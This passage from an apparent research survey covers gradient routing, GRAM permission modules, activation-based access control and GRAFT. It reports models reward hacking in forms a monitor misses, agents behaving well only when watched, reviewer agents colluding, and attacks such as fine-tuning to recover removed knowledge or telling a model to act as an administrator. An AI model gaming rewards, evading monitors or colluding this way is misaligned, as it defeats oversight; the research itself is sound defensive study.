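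These models were all too small for a meaningful test of dangerous knowledge, so the results, like those of Roland and colleagues, only measure how well the models predict text. Shilov and colleagues also expect that an attacker could put the missing information in the prompt, as with models trained on filtered data.

### Routing or filtering when labels are poor

The case for routing depends on labels being inaccurate, and labels for real training data usually are. Shilov and colleagues cite the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but 56% of the text it flags is not hazardous. Using it as a filter removes more than 8% of the training data, and the whole network still trains on the 2% of hazardous text it misses.

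The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a capable model learns dangerous facts from mislabelled text if they help it predict that text. Under filtering, the model can only store those facts in its general parameters. Under gradient routing, it can more easily use a module that already holds them, provided the module is large enough. By the essay's reading of the children's story results, routing raised the loss on tree stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3 when half of those stories were labelled. When a quarter were labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15.

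Filtering needs a separate training run for each capability profile, so covering every combination of the essay's 16 kinds of dangerous knowledge would take 65,536 runs. To improve labels, the essay also proposes that people who write sensitive documents insert agreed marker strings, one for each kind of danger, or attach a file that lists the dangerous passages by line.

The weak point in the evidence is that the researchers hid labels at random in the story experiments. The unlabelled tree stories were therefore just like the labelled ones, and a module trained on one set was bound to be useful for the other. A real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of text. It might catch textbook virology but overlook a lab notebook full of abbreviations, or a discussion in a language it handles badly. Features learned from the textbook would help less in predicting the notebook, so the main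 network might learn more from the notebook. The Wikipedia and virology experiments are closer to this situation, and routing still worked there, but neither measured leakage from the kinds of text that a classifier is most likely to miss.

With perfect labels, there is little reason to prefer selective masking to filtering. In the Spanish experiment, when the classifier caught every Spanish story, filtering matched selective masking at forgetting and did less harm to the model's English. A developer who wants a single model and can do without doubtful text has a good reason to filter.

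### Entanglement, settings and cost

Entanglement, the overlap between wanted and unwanted capabilities, is a problem for routing too. Cloud and colleagues ran into it when they trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers each and then reconstruct them. They wanted one half of the 32 numbers to describe only the digits 0 to 4 and the other half only 5 to 9. But an ordinary network trained only on 5 to 9 could also encode 0 to 4 well enough for a decoder to reconstruct them, because an 8 and a 3 share most of their curves. Filtering 0 to 4 out of the training data would therefore not have removed this ability. Routing separated the two groups of digits, but only with a heavy penalty that forced the network to use few of the 32 numbers at a time.

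Virology and the rest of biology may be entangled, more like the digits than like Spanish and English. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing a capability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it, and claim only that routing might achieve a better tradeoff. The Wikipedia results are consistent with that claim. Removing biology with selective masking came with a 38% penalty in medicine, chemistry and environment, compared with 7% for the weak filter. Some of the difference comes from losing biology that those subjects need, and some may be unnecessary damage, but the experiment can't separate the two.

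Another criticism is that the method is hard to tune. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that results depend heavily on which data to route, which part of the network to route it to and which weights to use. Trying many settings is practical with a 28-million-parameter model but takes far more compute with a large one. Selective masking has fewer settings because it doesn't use negative weights or word-by-word routing, and a module with one attention head and 64 neurons per layer worked for both Spanish and biology. The developer still has to decide how large to make the module and how strictly to isolate it.

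Gradient routing also reduces performance, which may decide whether anyone uses it. A commenter on the forum essay argued that leading developers would choose between routing and filtering by performance, and that filtering performs better. This was a strong objection to the 2024 method. When Shilov and colleagues applied that method to Wikipedia, the finished model was about as good as a weakly filtered model that was only 20% of the way through training. Selective masking cut the penalty to general performance to about 5%.

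The 5% penalty matters less the more models a developer needs. If a training run costs $100 million, the penalty amounts to about $5 million, so filtering is cheaper for a single restricted model. But the three knowledge profiles in the vaccine laboratory's first matrix would cost $300 million with filtering, which needs a separate run for each, and perhaps $105 million with a single routed run. The $105 million is a guess, because Shilov and colleagues tested only one module at a time and more modules might cost more.

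Other commenters on the essay worried about how the module might affect the rest of the model. One expected gradients flowing back through the module to teach the unwanted skill to earlier layers. This was a fair criticism of the 2024 method, which left many parameters free to learn from labelled text. Selective masking freezes everything outside the module on such text, except that in the Spanish experiment the table that turns tokens into numbers could still learn. Another commenter imagined a module that could detect from the marker strings when it was being trained, and at other times steer what the other parameters learned. Nobody has observed this, and it would take a far more capable model than any in these experiments. Selective masking reduces the opportunity for such steering by switching the module off on text known to be harmless, but the module stays active on unlabelled text.

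In practice, access control also requires the module to work when it is switched on, because the biology reader is supposed to have that knowledge. In the main Wikipedia experiment, the model before deletion had a penalty of 85% on biology, meaning it did about as well on the subject as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Only a few neurons had been allowed to learn biology. Shilov and colleagues then tried a larger module and let biology text update some of the shared parameters as well. The penalty with the module on fell to 30%, but the penalty with the module deleted also fell, from 99% to 88%, so more biology knowledge remained in the rest of the model. GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues use to build several modules into one model, has to make the same tradeoff for every module.

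## Switching parts of a model on and off by permission

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) builds a removable module for each restricted subject into one model, so an operator can choose after training which of those capabilities to leave on. Researchers at AE Studio developed it with collaborators at Anthropic and published it in July 2026. An earlier method, selective masking, used one module to remove one subject. With several modules, each must work without the others, and the rest of the model must work with any combination of them on.

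### One core and several modules

Each layer of a GRAM model contains a large MLP block, called the core, and a small module for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the blocks that are on:

output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ × module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ × module₂(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the list of numbers that enters the blocks, and each *m* is a switch set to 1 (on) or 0 (off). The core is always on. If the first module holds the model's knowledge of virology, an operator can run the model without that knowledge by setting *m*₁ to 0 in every layer.

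Roland and colleagues called an earlier version of GRAM a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, a learned router sends each token to a few of many small blocks. In GRAM, which has no router, the label on the text determines which modules are on during training, and the operator decides afterwards.

The training text comes in batches of one kind each, and two probabilities control what happens to a batch. The auxiliary spread is the chance that the shared parameters learn from a batch about a restricted subject. (The shared parameters are the core, the attention blocks and everything else outside the modules.) The core robustness is the chance that a random module is on while the model trains on general text. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues set these to 0.5 and 0.2:

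| Text in the batch | Share of such batches | Switched on | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% | Core | Shared parameters |
| General | 20% | Core and one random module | Shared parameters and that module |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Shared parameters and virology module |
| Virology | 50% | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

Setting both probabilities to 0 would give something close to selective masking. GRAM uses higher values, for reasons that depend on the measure its developers use to score their models.

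### The compute ratio

The compute ratio compares a restricted model with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size that trains on all the data. The researchers record the baseline's loss on each subject about 100 times during training, then find the point at which it matched the restricted model's final loss on that subject. If the baseline trained for 10,000 steps and reached that loss after 6,000, the ratio is 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the restricted model is as good as the finished baseline. Shilov and colleagues' compute penalty is one minus this ratio, so a ratio of 0.6 corresponds to a penalty of 40%.

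To find losses that fall between two measurements, the researchers fit a curve for each subject:

loss = *A* × (steps + *s*₀)^(−α)

The curve never levels off, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1. To illustrate a ratio of 0.6, if *A* is 10, *s*₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, the baseline's loss is 4.19 after 6,000 steps and 3.98 after 10,000. The ratio then means a loss increase of 0.21, or about 19% less probability on the correct token.

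A ratio of 0.6 on virology doesn't mean that the model has kept 60% of its virology knowledge, because even a model that has never seen a virology paper will have a ratio well above 0. It learns grammar, scientific style and some biology from other text, and all of these help it predict virology papers. The realistic target for a removed subject is therefore the ratio a filtered model gets.

### Removable story topics

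The first test used 2 million short children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues restricted the first four topics in alphabetical order, including alien encounters and deadlines, and trained a 26-million-parameter model with a module for each. This gave five profiles to test: no module on, or one of the four. They compared GRAM with five other ways to produce the same profiles:

- Data filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each profile.
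- Full fine-tuning first trains a model on general text only, then makes a complete copy for each topic and trains it further on that topic mixed with general text.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) starts from the same kind of general model but leaves its weights fixed. For each topic it learns a small correction to the weights, called an adapter, which the operator can add or remove.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method. It takes a model trained on everything and trains it to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on the unwanted text.
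- DEMix, which Cloud and colleagues had also tested, uses separate experts with no shared core.

The table gives compute ratios averaged over the profiles. The recovery test fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
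| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM matched filtering to within the uncertainty between runs, and it needed one training run instead of five. LoRA and full fine-tuning seem to remove more, but they were also worse at general stories. Like every method except filtering and MaxEnt, they had the same training budget as the baseline, but they used part of it on the branches, which left less for the general model. Some of their extra forgetting is probably just weaker storytelling. DEMix is an extreme case, because each expert had to learn English from its own small topic.

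MaxEnt's result is the most worrying for access control. The model's knowledge of the removed topics returned almost completely after the recovery test, so the model had mostly learned to suppress that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* about most of the unlearning methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge.

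The models' stories show the difference too. One test story opens with a character named Samuel waking before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. With the alien module on, GRAM continued with a small, glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields. A filtered model, trained without any alien stories, also produced a robot.

The same stories show what the two probabilities do. Here are the results for the lowest and highest auxiliary spread:

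| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | After recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

When the shared parameters learn from every batch, the model gets better at everything, including the capabilities it should have lost. Shilov and colleagues found the same tradeoff when they let biology text update part of the main network.

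Core robustness affects how well the model performs when its modules are switched on or off. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general stories. At 1, the score with every module off fell to 0.79, because the core had never been trained alone. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the model scored about 0.93 whether every module was off or one was on.

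Roland and colleagues also raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20 while keeping their total share of the training text at 20%. The values for general and kept topics stayed near 0.9. Those for removed topics rose modestly, staying between 0.65 and 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Four real subjects

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text from web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, which stood in for specialised code such as a company's private codebase. The general text included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so that a module couldn't appear useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

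Each module had a tenth as many neurons as the core. The software sampled text on the restricted subjects at three or four times its share of the data, to give the modules more training.

LoRA's adapters were the same size as GRAM's modules. A weight matrix in this model is 1,600 by 6,400, with about 10.2 million entries. LoRA stores its correction as the product of two smaller matrices, 1,600 by 128 and 128 by 6,400, which have about 1 million entries in total.

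GRAM and LoRA both performed similarly to filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. With its virology component on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology, and LoRA had about 0.95. Roland and colleagues write in their summary that both did better on the kept subjects than filtering did. They suggest that training GRAM on all four subjects helped it with each one.

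In the recovery test, an attacker received 512 passages (half a million tokens) from each removed subject. This is equivalent to perhaps fifty research papers, and to 1.3% of what the baseline had seen on the subject. The attacker could go through the passages up to 200 times, and the researchers used the attacker's best result at any point. GRAM, LoRA and filtering all resisted the attack well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

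This attacker is limited, since a virology department has far more than fifty papers. The test compares methods well, but it doesn't show how much effort a determined attacker would need.

The methods differ more in cost than in these results:

| Method | Training cost for five profiles | What the operator has to store |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Five runs | Five models |
| Full fine-tuning | One run's worth | Five models |
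| MaxEnt | One run's worth | Five models |
| LoRA | One run's worth | One model and four adapters |
| GRAM | One run's worth | One model with four modules |

On this evidence, a developer who already has a model trained on filtered data has little reason to start again with GRAM, because LoRA adapters can be added to that model and performed about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues point out, though, that the small amount of restricted text and the single pass through it favoured LoRA, whose adapters may be too small for longer training.

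In a separate comparison at 100 million parameters, they built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and LoRA's adapters as small MLPs. The shape of the added parts made little difference, but it mattered whether those parts trained alongside the core from the start or were added later.

### Combining subjects and coping with missing labels

GRAM did better than LoRA in two situations that would matter to an operator with many profiles.

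GRAM was as good at virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on, even though training never had more than one module on at a time. LoRA got worse at every subject when all four adapters were on. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better than LoRA's adapters. They report results for no modules, each module alone and all four together, but not for the other ten of the 16 possible profiles.

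The other situation is poor labelling, which the researchers tested by hiding the labels on half of the data and training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM switched on every module for it and let all the parameters learn. After the researchers removed all the restricted parts, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99. The likely explanation is absorption, as in the earlier gradient routing experiments, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

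Roland and colleagues needed modules about an eighth of the usual size to get this result. They also hid the labels at random, and they leave label errors that depend on the data to future work.

The evidence has a more specific gap for subagents, because the researchers measured this model only with every module off. Their results show that the restricted knowledge ended up somewhere in the modules, but not which module holds which subject. All four modules learned from every unlabelled batch, so some virology could have ended up in the cybersecurity module. An agent with only that module switched on would then know more virology than its profile allows. Measuring each module's effect on the other subjects would show whether this happened.

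### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the method works in larger models, the researchers trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, which is roughly the best amount for a fixed computing budget, and kept the restricted text at 1% of the general text. At each size, they also trained a LoRA model and one filtered model, which kept virology, for comparison.

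As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell for all three methods, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering throughout. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small baseline improves on virology mostly by learning general language, which a restricted model learns too, while a large baseline has already learned general language, so more of its improvement comes from learning virology itself.

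The trend is encouraging, but the ratio compares each model only with a baseline of its own size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. As models get larger, a restricted model may therefore become more dangerous even as it falls further behind its unrestricted counterpart.

Resistance to the recovery test also grew with model size, but some of that improvement comes from giving the attacker relatively less data. The attacker always had half a million tokens, equal to about a fifth of the virology data the baseline had trained on at 50 million parameters, but only about 0.2% at 5 billion.

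At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's result on kept virology jumped above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how their software combined gradients. A large batch doesn't fit in memory, so the software processes it in pieces and adds up the gradients before each update. In the smaller GRAM models, the way it combined them weakened what the modules learned, so the researchers compensated by training the modules on more text about their subjects. For the largest model, they switched to a method that keeps each module's gradients separate, but still used the extra text.

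A check at 200 million parameters supports the explanation. Without any extra text, the new method raised GRAM's ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed its ratio on removed ones. This was a single run, as were the GRAM runs at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The jump is probably weak evidence about the effect of scale, and the real trend for kept virology is likely flatter than it looks in the graph.

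### One model for several subagents

With GRAM, the vaccine laboratory could use one trained model to serve a different profile to each subagent. No agent in the laboratory's first matrix needs more than one module, so every profile is one that Roland and colleagues tested. With 800-million-parameter models, filtering would require three models with 2.4 billion parameters in total. A GRAM model with modules for virology and cybersecurity would have about 0.9 billion.

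The software that runs the agents would read each agent's row in the matrix and set the switches before every call to the model. The switches need the same protection as any other permission. If the planner could set them, it could turn on the virology module for the programmer with a single tool call. Anyone who copies the complete weights gets every module, so an agent on a less trusted machine should receive a copy without the modules it isn't allowed to use. Roland and colleagues suggest the same precaution for models with publicly released weights.

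A switch can also be set partway between off and on. When the researchers raised a module's switch gradually from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on its subject rose steadily from its level with the module removed to about the baseline's, and general text was unaffected. The laboratory might use this to give its planner some virology knowledge, enough to write sensible instructions, but nobody has measured what an agent can do with a module partly on.

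All of this is an inference from experiments on single models. The experiments tested one profile at a time, and the models never exchanged messages. The models also weren't agents, since they had only learned to predict text.

Further training to turn such a model into a subagent might also erode the separation. For example, if the instruction data discussed viruses, the shared parameters could learn some virology from it. The developer could route that data too, but how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions is still an open question.

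The compute ratio also measures prediction rather than an agent's ability to complete tasks. There is some evidence that switching off the virology part of the model affects the intended knowledge. In a sentence about the herpes virus, it mainly made terms such as "latency" and "viral" harder to predict and barely affected grammatical words. But the researchers chose such sentences as illustrations, and a model that predicts virology papers poorly might still complete one dangerous step in a laboratory protocol.

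A reader of the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether removing knowledge from a model would still help once models can work it out for themselves. One reply was that learning virology in context could require reading millions of tokens. Needing to read that much is a real obstacle for an isolated agent, but less of one when another agent can supply the relevant page.

Anthropic hasn't tested GRAM at the scale of its leading models or in the systems it uses to train them. Building it into those systems would take considerable engineering, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity. That complexity is most justified when a developer needs many profiles and has unreliable labels. Even if it is built well, the method could still fail for some subjects because of entanglement.

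### Checking credentials when a module switches on

In GRAM, the operator has to decide in advance which modules an agent may use. Wybitul's proposal leaves them all available and checks the user's credentials only when the model activates a module. If the user lacks the right credential, the software stops the answer.

The module is one part of a larger framework. Experts would first divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. In an example from pathogen biology, anyone may ask for basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system might refuse a request when the user clearly lacks a required credential, and name that credential, but answer a borderline request and keep a more detailed log.

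Wybitul considers three ways to recognise restricted content. Using a separate model for each category would be robust but impractical to maintain. An outside classifier is the most practical option today, but it is often less capable than the model it monitors, and an attacker can exploit the difference. The third option, putting each restricted subject in its own module within the model, would avoid that problem because the model's own use of the knowledge would signal that the content is restricted. To build the modules, a developer would make a model unlearn the restricted subjects, then train a new model to imitate the result while routing each subject to its own module. The new model would also have to learn to switch on a module only when it is relevant.

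Access checks might cause users little inconvenience. Wybitul estimated from a keyword search of conversation topics that only 0.85% of requests to Claude concern the biology of pathogens, so even a crude system that checked all of them would affect few people. An identity check costs under $2 per user. However, the system would link people's names to their questions, and researchers in countries without a suitable certificate could lose access.

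With subagents, the credential would be the agent's row in the matrix. The signal could be useful even when access is allowed, because it would give the laboratory a record of each time an agent drew on virology. GRAM's switches provide no such record. Nobody has built a system with this check, though, and the check would depend on the module holding essentially all of the restricted knowledge. In the gradient routing experiments, some knowledge leaked into the main network, where a model could use it without triggering the check.

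### Permissions applied to activations

Two methods from 2026 change a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, according to the user's permissions, without changing its weights. Both start from the finding that telling a model about a user's permissions shifts its activations in a consistent direction, so that the activations for different permissions form separate clusters.

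*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents AAAC, a method that needs no training. AAAC averages the activations for sample questions from each company department, such as finance or legal, and uses each average as an anchor. When a user asks a question, AAAC measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that user's department. It lets the model answer if they are close and refuses if they are far. If they are in between, it pushes them towards the user's anchor and slightly away from the others.

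In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small adjustment for each permission level and apply it only along the few directions in which permissions matter. In one model, 13 directions out of 3,584 captured 80% of the variation. They tested it on healthcare documents. Each of four roles, such as doctor or accountant, has its own type of document, and the user's permission level determines which fields the model may reveal.

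| Measure and model | No permission rules | Rules in the prompt | Adjusted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAC: successful attacks, Llama3-8B | 90.3% | 27.8% | 9.3% |
| AAAC: successful attacks, Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 27.8% | 10.1% |
| PERMIT: answers with leaks, LLaMA3.1-8B | 96.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% |
| PERMIT: answers with leaks, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |

Both methods clearly outperformed written rules. With PERMIT, LLaMA3.1-8B answered about as accurately as it did with rules in the prompt. When attackers told the model to act as an administrator, it leaked restricted information in 1.0% of answers, compared with 14.0% with written rules. AAAC made answers 10 to 25% slower, and Zhang and colleagues tested it only on single questions, so it could miss information that leaks gradually over a long conversation. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using PERMIT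 in addition to existing access control.

Under both methods the knowledge stays in the weights, so a restricted model is more like one that refuses to answer than one that can't. An agent could also defeat them if it obtained another agent's permission setting. But unlike GRAM, they can limit how a model uses information it has just read. If the programmer needs a patient table for its analysis, switching modules on or off won't stop it from repeating a patient's name to the planner, but a method like PERMIT might.

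Zhang and colleagues chose activations partly because they consider it impractical to separate restricted knowledge from general ability by dividing up a model's parameters. GRAM's results suggest that this can be practical, at least when the developer plans the division before training. The disagreement may stem from the kind of knowledge being separated. Virology has its own literature and vocabulary, while a company's finance and legal departments may answer the same question from largely the same facts.

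## Confining unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning

Removing knowledge of virology from the programmer would not stop the reviewer from passing its colleague's faulty scripts. A reviewer that colludes in this way needs only the skills of an honest one, which are reading code, noticing faults and writing verdicts, but it tends to use them differently.

### Capabilities and dispositions

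Cloud and colleagues distinguish between capabilities and dispositions in a network's processing. A capability is the processing that a behaviour requires, and a disposition is any other processing that determines whether the behaviour happens. For example, in an agent that can walk to a red tile or a blue one, recognising the tiles and working out the shortest path to each are capabilities. If another part of the network takes both paths as input and selects the red one, that part is a disposition. These definitions are informal, and the boundary may be blurred in a real network.

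Some collusion depends on special capabilities, such as hiding a message in ordinary text, but tacit collusion between the programmer and the reviewer doesn't. The laboratory could therefore remove knowledge of one subject after another without affecting it.

*PROVE* (2026) gives some evidence that collusion can be a disposition. It studies agents that check each other's work and learn from feedback to accept work without the evidence their instructions require. Fewer than 200 training interactions cut this collusion from 65.0% to 1.0% on new sequences of tasks, with no detectable change in task success. The trained agents still received feedback that contradicted the evidence, but they no longer based their verdicts on it.

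Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions, such as the disposition to hack, to be easier to confine than entangled capabilities. But deleting a disposition can leave the model behaving badly, because its remaining parts must handle situations they may never have trained on. Developers can repair such damage with further training after removing a capability, but that training might bring back a deleted disposition.

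### The 2024 gridworld experiment

Cloud and colleagues first tried to confine a behaviour during reinforcement learning in 2024. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and each attempt gets a score called the reward. The software then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores.

The agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. An attempt ended when the agent reached either one or had taken 32 steps. The researchers wanted an agent that went to the diamond, but they could only sometimes check which square it had reached. At an oversight level of 5%, the diamond's square and the ghost's square each had a 5% chance of being watched. The agent could see which squares were watched, so it could learn to behave well only when watched.

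The network had two experts, one for each square, and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either square earned the same reward. When the agent reached a watched square, the software updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour it. When the square was unwatched, it updated the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the expert for the diamond square.

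The experiment compared this with two simpler methods. The first penalised the agent for reaching a watched ghost and rewarded it for reaching anything else. The agent learned to avoid watched ghosts and to go to unwatched ones that were nearer than the diamond. The second method discarded every attempt that ended at an unwatched square, and below 40% oversight its agent never learned the task properly.

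With 5% oversight, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods with six times as much. It still achieved a nontrivial score at 1%. However, it would walk into a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. The network had only about 273,000 parameters, and the experiment had just two behaviours to separate.

### GRAFT: two adapters and a fallible monitor

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) applied the idea to language models. Its method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), deals with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by cheating. GRAFT assumes that the developer has a classifier, called a monitor, that flags some forms of cheating and always misses others.

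GRAFT starts from a finished model and leaves its weights fixed. It adds two small MLPs to every layer, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter, which have no effect until they have learned something. In the largest reinforcement learning experiment, the two together added about 0.7% to the model's parameters. The monitor's verdict determines which adapter learns from an attempt:

| Attempt | Adapters switched on | What learns |
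|---|---|---|
| Main task, not flagged | Both | Both adapters |
| Main task, flagged | Both | Forget adapter only, at double strength |
| Anchor task | Retain adapter | Retain adapter |

Anchor tasks resemble the main task but ideally leave no opportunity to cheat. They train the retain adapter to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes after training.

The usual way to use a monitor is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it flags an attempt. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average, because the model sometimes fails, while every form of cheating earns 1. With a penalty of 2, cheating that the monitor catches earns −1, but cheating it misses still earns 1, so training favours the uncaught form over honest work. Under GRAFT, both forms of cheating still earn 1 on the main task, so the model gains nothing by switching from one to the other. The monitor affects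 where in its parameters the model learns to cheat, and deleting the forget adapter should then remove much of the cheating.

Training at double strength on flagged attempts prevents the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. Two adapters learn from an unflagged attempt but only one from a flagged attempt, so without the doubling, the whole model would learn cheating more slowly when the monitor caught it. Adam, the rule that turns gradients into updates, normally adjusts for the size of recent gradients, which would cancel the doubling. Ward and colleagues therefore calculate that size from the gradients before masking.

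They also leave flagged attempts out of the average that the software compares the other attempts with. In the standard method, the model makes several attempts at one problem, and the software reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose two flagged cheats and one honest success each earn 1, while an honest failure earns 0. The average is 0.75, so the success gets +0.25 and the failure −0.75 (before a rescaling step). The retain adapter learns only from the two honest attempts, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. Without the flagged attempts, the average falls to 0.5, and the honest attempts get +0.5 and −0.5.

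### Results with an 8-billion-parameter model

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle that the model answered in code. An automatic check set the reward, and the model could cheat it in three ways. The monitor caught every case of one kind of cheating and none of the other two. Ward and colleagues used ordinary programming problems as anchor tasks.

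The model had already been through some fine-tuning that made it cheat occasionally, so that reinforcement learning would have something to strengthen. These are the cheating rates on puzzles that allowed it:

| Method | Attempts with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Reward penalty | About 26%, in a form the monitor missed |
| GRAFT without routing | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | Up to 38%, in the form the monitor caught |
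| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model entirely stopped using the form of the behaviour that the monitor caught and learned one that it missed. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's flags might have concluded that this model was honest. On those two measures, the penalty was the best method other than GRAFT.

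Deleting an adapter isn't enough on its own. In the version without routing, both adapters were trained on every attempt, and the model still cheated on more than a fifth of its attempts after one adapter was deleted.

GRAFT also made the model better at the task. On a version of the puzzle where cheating was impossible, its solve rate rose by about 16 percentage points according to the main text, but by 19 points according to an appendix table, from 60.2% before training to 79.2% after. By either figure, the gain was about as large as that of the best other method.

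The forget adapter seems to have learned a broader tendency to cheat, not just one trick. On different programming problems, the model with both adapters on cheated 39.6% of the time, mostly in a way it hadn't seen during GRAFT training. Deleting the forget adapter reduced this to 9.9%, close to the starting model's 11.5%. However, the tendency depended on the prompts' wording. In four of five further variants of the prompts, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

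GRAFT's advantage also shrank on an easier version of the experiment, in which only half of the puzzles allowed cheating. There, GRAFT did no better than inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable and removes that instruction afterwards. Inoculation prompting doesn't need a monitor to flag each attempt to cheat, so a developer might reasonably try it first.

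### Six toy tasks and a larger model

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks. In one task, the model earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering a question about an object, and 0.1 for each of four unnecessary words it could add on certain questions. The monitor caught three of the words, and with a reward penalty, the model consistently used the fourth.

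For these tasks, the researchers couldn't easily find anchor tasks that were different enough from the main ones yet still useful. Instead, they used the main task itself as the anchor, with the forget adapter switched off and a penalty for flagged attempts. They ran 128 of these anchor attempts for every 512 attempts with both adapters on. This exposed the retain adapter to some penalties, so the experiment is a less pure test of routing than the Qwen3-8B one.

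GRAFT still left less cheating than any other method tested, and the model never learned to prefer the uncaught forms of cheating. Even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the cases it could recognise, GRAFT often reduced cheating a lot. However, it often did worse than penalties at the intended task. Without the anchor tasks, this model's performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six tasks and below the starting model's level on a third, whereas leaving them out had made no significant difference for Qwen3-8B.

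Two failures show that GRAFT depends on the monitor catching enough of the cheating and on the model still making some honest attempts. In an addition task, the researchers swapped the forms of cheating that the monitor caught with those it missed, and the GRAFT model then cheated about 60% of the time. The same swap did little harm on two other tasks because the monitor could still catch a substantial share of the cheating. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model came to cheat on every problem, even where cheating earned nothing. The retain adapter couldn't learn to sort because there were no honest attempts left to reward. A penalty worked slightly better there because it made honest attempts worthwhile again.

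The largest experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train Qwen3-32B on records of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of those, so about 44% of the unlabelled records still contained cheating.

They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The GRAFT model cheated on none of them. The untrained model and a model trained only on honest records each cheated on about 30%, and GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. The result is striking, but each method had only one training run. Without the prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an instruction to cheat may be undesirable, since a user might have a legitimate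 reason to give it.

### Why uncaught cheating sometimes disappears

The retain adapter does learn from cheating that the monitor misses, so it isn't obvious why GRAFT works so well. Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations, which could all be partly true.

One possible explanation is that the model never discovers the uncaught forms of cheating. If it already gets full reward by cheating in the caught way, another way to cheat earns it nothing more. This fits the Qwen3-8B results, where the uncaught forms never became common. But it can't explain the Qwen3-32B results, because those records contained unlabelled cheating from the start.

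The second explanation is that the forget adapter makes uncaught cheating likely before the retain adapter has learned it, and an attempt that was already likely produces only a small update. The third is absorption by the forget adapter, but the evidence for it is weak here because update sizes didn't differ clearly between the adapters, whereas they did in Shilov and colleagues' experiments.

The design of the adapters also matters. Ward and colleagues got weaker separation with LoRA adapters than with small MLPs, probably because two LoRA adapters correct the same weight matrix and so tend to learn similar things from unflagged attempts, whereas small MLPs have their own internal neurons. Roland and colleagues had found that the choice between the two made little difference, but their modules stored knowledge of subjects, and most of their training data had labels.

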